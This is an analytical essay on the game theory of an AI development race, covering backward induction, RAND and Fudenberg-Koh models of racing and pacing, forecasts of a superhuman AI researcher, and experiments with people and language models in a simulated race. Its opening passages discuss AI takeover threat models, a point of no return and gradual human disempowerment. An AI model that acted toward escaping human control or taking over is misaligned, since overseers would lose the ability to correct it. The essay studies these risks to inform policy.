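*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes three events that may happen at different times: AI takes over AI research, human decisions stop being able to change the outcome (the point of no return), and an AI takeover becomes visible. If the point of no return comes well before a visible takeover, the last round may pass without anyone recognizing it, and rivals would then have no special reason to defect in it.

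There are also reasons to doubt that the race has a finish line. The Lowy Institute essay mostly asserts, rather than shows, that the winner would have a monopoly, and rivals may be able to copy technology they can't develop themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if American companies trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Mowshowitz accepts that self-improvement doesn't begin at a single moment and that people will probably lose the ability to change course little by little, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return.

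Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose power without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. In their scenario, AI gradually replaces people as workers, consumers and decision-makers, and institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. The economy may grow quickly throughout, which would hide the loss.

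An AI race has no obvious last round for rivals to reason back from. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to be effectively irreversible, so the chance that human rivals will still have meaningful decisions to make might shrink each year, and a gradual decline can also unravel cooperation.

### When the chance of another round falls

Let *w*₁ be the probability that round two follows round one, *w*₂ the probability that round three follows round two, and so on. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting against grim trigger gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round that takes place. Round two takes place with probability *w*₁ and round three with probability *w*₁*w*₂, so grim trigger holds now only if

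*w*₁ + *w*₁*w*₂ + *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃ + … ≥ 1.

The left side is the number of further rounds that the players expect. If every *w* is the same, the condition gives the familiar threshold of 1/2. If they differ, the condition must also hold in each later round, with the sum starting from that round.

Suppose everyone knows that *w* is 0.9 in the first ten rounds and 0.4 from round 11 on. Nobody knows which round will be the last, and the game has no maximum length. In round one, the players expect 6.1 further rounds, about six times as many as they need. But in round 11 they expect only

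0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67,

so both defect in that round and every later one. In round ten they expect 1.5 further rounds, which looks like enough, but they will defect in all of those rounds whatever happens now. Defecting in round ten therefore costs them nothing. The same reasoning applies to round nine and each earlier round, so the players never cooperate. The same thing happens whenever everyone knows a date after which *w* will stay below 1/2. Uncertainty about the last round doesn't help if the players can all see the start of the final stretch.

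Now suppose that nobody can tell when the bad stretch begins. The first round is safe, and in each later round there is a 10 percent chance that *w* drops from 0.9 to 0.4 for good. On average this still happens in round 11. As the game goes on, the players have more reason to suspect that the drop has already happened, but each new round is also evidence that it hasn't. Their estimate of the chance that it has happened rises toward 18 percent and stays there. At that point, the probability of another round is

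0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.81.

The probability of another round never falls below 0.81, so the players always expect at least 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, further rounds. They can cooperate for as long as the game lasts, even though the bad stretch will eventually come if the game goes on long enough.

Even if an alarm announced the drop, the players would cooperate until it sounded and defect from then on. Before the alarm, the chance that another safe round follows is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Cooperation would unravel only if the players knew the date of the drop in advance.

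If the probability of another round, *w*, falls toward 1/2 without ever going below it, whether cooperation can survive depends on the payoffs. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. If a lone defector gets 4, cheating gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each later round. The players can always expect slightly more than one further round, so cooperation can survive. If a lone defector gets 5, cheating gains 3 points, so the players need to expect at least one and a half further rounds. Eventually they expect fewer, and cooperation unravels backward from that point.

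### Restraint in degrees

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the continuation probability shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out cooperation. Defecting always gains at least 1 point, and eventually the future is worth too little to outweigh that gain. Since both players will defect from that point on, they also defect in every earlier round.

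The result can differ if players can cooperate a little. In the effort game described earlier, each player's payoff is twice the other's effort minus the square of their own. Suppose the continuation probability starts at 0.4 and halves every round, and the players plan to set their effort at half that probability. If either cheats, both choose zero effort from then on.

| Continuation probability | Planned effort | Gain from cheating now | Expected loss in the next round |
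|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0760 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0195 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 |

The expected loss remains about twice the gain however far the probability falls, because halving the effort cuts the temptation to a quarter but the benefit of cooperating only by about half. Even this slight cooperation gives the players something to lose. If the continuation probability was 0.9 before it fell to 0.4, they could sustain an effort of 0.63 in the round just before the drop and full effort in every earlier round.

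Bernheim and Dasgupta prove that, in smooth games of this kind, some cooperation is possible only if the probabilities decline "slowly". In terms of logarithms, the sum

ln(*w*₁)/2 + ln(*w*₂)/4 + ln(*w*₃)/8 + …

must not fall to minus infinity. This is a generous definition of slow, since a probability that halves every round passes. One that squares itself every round, going from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, fails.

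AI developers can show restraint in degrees, for example by testing a model for an extra week or training it with slightly less computing power. But the result requires that a developer lose almost nothing by taking the first small step of restraint. That seems plausible for a week of testing that also improves the product, but less so near the end of the race, when finishing a day later could mean losing.

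### What forecasters now expect

The most influential recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on a combined benchmark have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

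The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply in response. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

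Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Basis of the forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each benchmark point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
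| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Opinions outside the group vary. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that many people remain skeptical.

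These dates would matter for cooperation only if reaching the milestone ended the game, which is uncertain. If the game ended when AI beat top experts, with a constant risk of ending each round and one round every six months, the AI Futures Project's range would imply a continuation probability of about 0.63 to 0.83, or an average of 1.7 to 4.8 further rounds. That is enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with the standard payoffs, but well short of the eight rounds needed if defecting against a cooperator brings 10 points.

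The assumption of constant risk is probably too optimistic for 2027, since Lifland and colleagues expect progress to accelerate. But disagreement among forecasters can keep the risk from looking permanently high. Suppose rivals give a 60 percent chance to a fast forecast, under which *w* is 0.4, and a 40 percent chance to a slow forecast, under which *w* is 0.95. If they knew the fast forecast was right, they would defect at once. Instead, they put the chance of a second round at 0.62. If that round takes place, the slow forecast becomes more credible, and their estimate rises to 0.74 for a third round and, if that also takes place, to 0.83 for a fourth. Cooperation can therefore hold from the start, even though both sides think the fast forecast is more likely to be right.

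### Private belief and common knowledge

A developer may believe that the end of the race is near without knowing whether its rivals believe it too. Backward induction requires common knowledge of the end, but much of the best evidence about it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

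Public statements can also differ from private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and added in the private version that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

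*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) shows that keeping deadlines secret can sustain cooperation. Two players each know a private deadline by which they will leave, and the game ends when the first one does. Suppose Ann knows that the next round will be her last. She will defect in it, but she may still want to cooperate now. Cooperating now loses her 1 point, but if Bob's deadline is later than hers, it keeps him cooperating in the next round, which gains her 2 points. So she should cooperate now if there is at least an even chance that his deadline is later.

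If the deadlines are independent and usually far off, both players can cooperate until their own last round. With the standard payoffs, this plan fails if the chance that they share a deadline is one third or more. Salmi proves that even then, for almost any chance short of certainty, players can cooperate for most of a long game by choosing randomly between cooperating and defecting as their deadlines approach. An AI race with only a few decisions left may be too short for this. The player with the earlier deadline also defects without warning, so a rival that relied on the other side's ignorance could lose a lot.

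Forecasts of the race's end are much more public than the evidence behind them. *AI 2027* reached millions of people, including the US Vice President, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of such forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported the group's November forecast and METR's figures within two days of the forecast's release.

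Officials in Washington and Beijing can therefore read the same forecast and know that the other side can read it too, but they may not believe it. An American official who finds it convincing may think that Chinese officials regard it as company hype, or that they believe it but think the Americans don't. According to the essay, forecasts have so far done more to attract attention than to reduce ignorance. As long as that is true, both sides can know about the predicted end without having common knowledge that it is near.

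### What better forecasting would change

Forecasting systems that both sides trusted could remove much of this doubt. If rivals used the same system, each could see the other's estimate and know that the other had seen its own. People may also come to trust forecasts of early dates more. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

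A better forecast would not necessarily reveal an end to the race. If the critical breakthrough could come at any time, an accurate system would report a roughly steady risk, and cooperation could survive. The danger to cooperation comes from a forecast precise enough for both sides to agree on a date after which the continuation probability will stay too low to sustain it. Forecasts are still far from that precise. Estimates from the AI Futures Project's methods differ by more than a year, and its model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the project now infers from METR's report.

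Measurement may also become harder as the end of an AI race gets closer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. A forecasting system with access to all the secrets would still have to resolve this ambiguity.

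The date also depends on what the rivals decide. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if developers don't deliberately slow down. If a pacing agreement would push the date back, the rivals can't treat the forecast as a fixed deadline. The agreement would be easier to keep if they expected it to hold, because they would have more future rounds to protect, but defection would be more attractive if they expected it to fail, because the end would be closer.

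Inspectors need to tell rivals whether the other side is keeping the agreement, but an inspector who publishes everything may also show both sides how little time is left. Salmi suggests that organizations facing a major change may do better to inform people privately, so that no one is sure what their colleagues know. An inspector could similarly confirm that a developer had kept its promises without revealing how fast its research was moving. But even limited disclosure can greatly shift expectations. METR published its conclusion about Anthropic without most of the evidence, and Lifland and colleagues still name its report as the biggest reason for their new forecast.

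## Whether the payoffs of an AI race favor defection

A known last round makes cooperation unravel only if the players would defect in it. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would, but lowering one payoff can change that. For example, defecting against a cooperator might bring 1.5 points instead of 3, while mutual cooperation still brings each player 2, mutual defection 1, and cooperating against a defector 0. A player who expects the other to cooperate then does better by cooperating too, even in the last round. Because last-round defection is no longer certain, backward induction doesn't rule out cooperation in earlier rounds, and two players can cooperate throughout a ten-round game.

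Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game. A player defects out of distrust of the other player, since defecting against a cooperator wouldn't earn more points. If an AI race has payoffs like these, a visible end threatens cooperation much less.

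### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive the conditions under which a race is one game or the other. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

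A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game if *c* is larger. For example, let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.3, so that accelerating alone gains 16 points before the cost. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
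| **Both stay at the baseline** | 60 | 60 |
| **The country accelerates alone** | 66 | 46 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 30 |
| **Only the other accelerates** | 34 | 14 |

If the harm from acceleration is 10, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, but if the harm is 30, accelerating is better only if the other country accelerates too. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the harm. One accelerating country is enough to cause all of it, so a country that holds back while its rival accelerates reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

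Changing that assumption can change the equilibrium. Suppose the first country to accelerate causes 10 units of harm and the second adds 20. A country whose rival is already accelerating would then get 34 by holding back and 30 by accelerating too, so mutual acceleration would no longer be an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues list this kind of added risk as a possible extension of their model.

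They also study a repeated version in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Let *p* be the probability that it doesn't arrive in the present round, and leave aside what the countries earn from weaker AI along the way. With a cost of 10 and grim trigger, a country that accelerates gets 66 if AGI arrives at once. Otherwise both countries race from then on, and it can expect 50. Restraint, which is worth 60, is better when

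66(1 − *p*) + 50*p* < 60,

or when *p* is above 0.375. Countries that would race if they had only one decision to make can therefore hold back while AGI still seems some way off. But if both know that the next round is the last, both accelerate in it, and restraint unravels from there. With a cost of 30, they could hold back to the end.

In RAND's second report, Root starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, and so does allowing preemptive strikes. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. In both reports, then, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared danger is small compared with the prize.

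### How dangerous the race must be

Some people reject the label outright. They argue that it treats winning as safe, although whoever builds a superintelligent AI may lose control of it. Suppose winning is worth *W* more than mutual restraint, a catastrophe is worth *D* less, and *q* is the probability that the winner's AI causes one. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. It is worse than holding back when

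*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large.

How bad it would be to lose the race makes no difference to this threshold, because a country whose rival holds back has no race to lose. Fear of losing matters for trust instead. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, that a catastrophe is nine times worse, and that two countries that both build have equal chances of winning:

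| Chance of catastrophe | Value of building alone, in units of *W* | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Building is always better |
| 11% | −0.1 | 90% |
| 20% | −1.0 | 44% |
| 50% | −4.0 | 11% |

The critics are right that a serious risk of catastrophe changes the game, but near the threshold the change makes little practical difference. At an 11 percent risk, the race is already a coordination game, yet it makes sense for a country to hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that its rival will too.

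Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one government puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first will build whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will build too. Companies that recognize the danger may still race. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and above a critical market size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also slow firms down, because they may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments.

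### Keeping pace with safety

A model with a single choice between racing and restraint leaves out advances in safety research. A company that slows down today may be able to speed up later at less risk. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this possibility in a game between two firms.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no risk. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per year, generally rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety, but the arithmetic is simplest if it jumps to a constant *h* as soon as capability exceeds safety.

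A firm's profits grow at a rate *a* from its own progress and shrink at a rate *b* from its rival's. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Suppose they start level with each other and with safety. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at *a* − *b* a year. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), but there is no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, the total value per unit of initial profit is

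1/(*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*)) for racing, and

1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) for pacing.

Pacing is at least as good when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right side is the growth that both firms give up by pacing. With *g* at 0.5, *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.3, it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year. Pacing is therefore worthwhile if racing would carry an annual chance of disaster of roughly 10 percent or more. Below that, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, because either firm could do better by racing whatever the other did.

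Above that level, pacing is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh first look at strategies that depend only on current capability and safety. In their pacing strategy, two equally capable firms advance together, only as fast as safety does. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless the leader is too far above the safety level.

Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. Imagine a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what. By slowing to the speed of safety until the rival catches up, the leader avoids the hazard for a while but loses growth of (1 − *g*)*a*, or 0.25 a year. The damage from the rival's progress is the same either way, so *b* drops out. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.25. This gives three regions:

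| Hazard per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Only racing |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. They can sustain it with grim trigger, where each threatens to race forever after any breach.

Faster safety research helps by reducing the cost of restraint. If *g* rose to 0.8, the two thresholds would fall to 0.04 and 0.10. Rapid commercial growth works against pacing. If the profits of two racing firms doubled every year, *a* − *b* would be about 0.69. With *g* at 0.5, pacing would then require a hazard of about 0.35, which means a 29 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI companies. The firms in the model also know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagreed,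 the firm with the lowest estimate of the risk could start the race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete forever, so they have no last round to reason back from. If both firms knew a date on which all profits would stop, then near that date a firm could race without fearing its rival's response. Racing would make its own profits grow faster by 0.25 a year, so it would race if the hazard was below 0.25. Pacing would therefore unravel in the middle region. If the hazard was above 0.25, each firm would keep pacing until the last day as long as it expected the other to. A prize for finishing ahead would raise the hazard needed to sustain pacing.

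### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh represent hidden models by adding a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement can race in secret for the length of the lag. Once its rival notices, both firms race at the same speed, so the firm that defected keeps its lead. If the hazard is between the two thresholds, pacing survives only when the lag is short enough.

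Waiting for safety has a similar limit. If both firms are already ahead of the safety level, they have to pause until it catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard during the pause. If that would take too long, they do better by racing on. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 0.3, the limits are:

| Hazard per year | Longest pause that level firms accept | Longest hidden lag that pacing survives |
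|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 1.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 | 2 years | Any lag |

Firms that start pacing early therefore have a better chance than firms that wait until their capabilities are far ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the lag. Their model assumes that a hidden system creates no risk before deployment. If an internal system could cause a disaster, racing in secret would be more dangerous for the firm and so less tempting.

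### Stopping for good

In the pacing model, a firm can pause and resume whenever it likes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. Risk comes only from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

Backward induction helps cooperation in this game, which is almost the reverse of its effect in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the firms reach a point where either would stop if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too. If each firm observes the other perfectly and both are known to be rational, neither goes further.

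The stopping point is not necessarily safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of time, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by then. Two evenly matched rivals can continue until about 3.5, which raises the chance to 78 percent.

Slow detection can remove even this limit. If a firm stops and its rival learns of this only much later, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, which puts the firm that stopped first at a disadvantage. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they race for too long.

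Doubt about the rival also makes cooperation harder here, whereas in the 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues, a small chance that the rival reciprocates is enough to sustain cooperation in a long game. In the AI race, each firm fears that the other may keep going no matter what. When the firms have little confidence in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of confidence, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. When confidence is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help at intermediate levels, because a firm also loses less by waiting until it has seen the other stop.

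### People in a simulated race

These models assume that players know their own interests and act on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave, in which pairs of participants recruited online played competing companies. In each round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies shared the prize.

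Each Unsafe choice also increased a company's risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent if it chose Unsafe in every round. Only a company that won or tied faced this risk, and it lost everything it had earned if a setback occurred. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

A single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gets 2 points if both choose Unsafe and only 1 if both choose Safe. The prize changes that at the higher risk levels. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two companies that always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize but has a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so it can expect about 99 points. If both do this in the same round, each can expect only 54.

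Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that the best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's last move. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe.

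Falling behind was also associated with Unsafe choices, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each further step a company was behind. This difference was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models and not significant in the other. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice were slightly lower for those further behind. Since participants' earlier choices determined who was ahead, the study can't establish that falling behind caused the difference.

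### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
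| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73–83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, a difference that an average across risk levels can hide. These choices fit the payoffs well. Over nine rounds at the lowest risk, two companies that always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 from always choosing Safe. At the highest risk, two companies that always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7 points each.

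The instructions had an even larger effect than the choice of model. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with different personas, switching the prompt from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

A model may also choose a move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. It played differently when shown verified arithmetic. These errors are a good reason to distrust simulations that use small models, but they don't establish that the seven models made the same mistakes. Claude Opus 5's play responded sharply to risk, which suggests that at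 least one of the seven accounted for the main trade-off.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies. With no persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position. So the effect of falling behind varies between language models.

Neither experiment tests unraveling before a visible end, because the players never knew which round was the last and always faced at least an 80 percent chance of another. Announcing the last round would be easy. The payoffs suggest that if the ninth round were announced as the last, two companies that had chosen Safe for eight rounds would each have a strong reason to choose Unsafe in the ninth, when the other could no longer respond. Comparing announced and hidden endings would show whether people and models anticipate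 this, and how early they start choosing Unsafe.

### Calls for restraint in 2026

Some leaders of AI companies have described preferences that sound like those in a coordination game. As Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

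Fudenberg and Koh report that by September Amodei was publicly calling for companies to pace the frontier, and that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

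Such statements are weak evidence about the payoffs, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma also wants the other to cooperate and prefers mutual restraint to a race. A company that expected to cheat on an informal agreement could still sincerely want a law that bound everyone, including itself. Evidence that distinguished the two games would show whether a company holds back when it believes its rivals are doing so and nobody is forcing it to.

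Anthropic has slowed some of its own work, at some disadvantage to itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

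The delay will probably change the pace of the race very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

A company for which racing was always better would not accept even a small delay unless it got something in return. Anthropic may get something, since better security protects its models from theft, better alignment makes them more useful, and visible caution may win over customers, employees and regulators. A company could want all of these even if it expected its rivals to race. The delay is therefore evidence that some restraint requires little sacrifice, and such restraint is the easiest kind to sustain when the future is uncertain. It is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a delay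 that could make it lose the lead.

Other companies' responses will be more informative. If rivals postponed comparable training runs because Anthropic had, and resumed when it did, they would be following the kind of conditional strategy that sustains cooperation in repeated games. They would need to know whether Anthropic had really delayed, and without evaluators inside the company, they might not find out until its next release.
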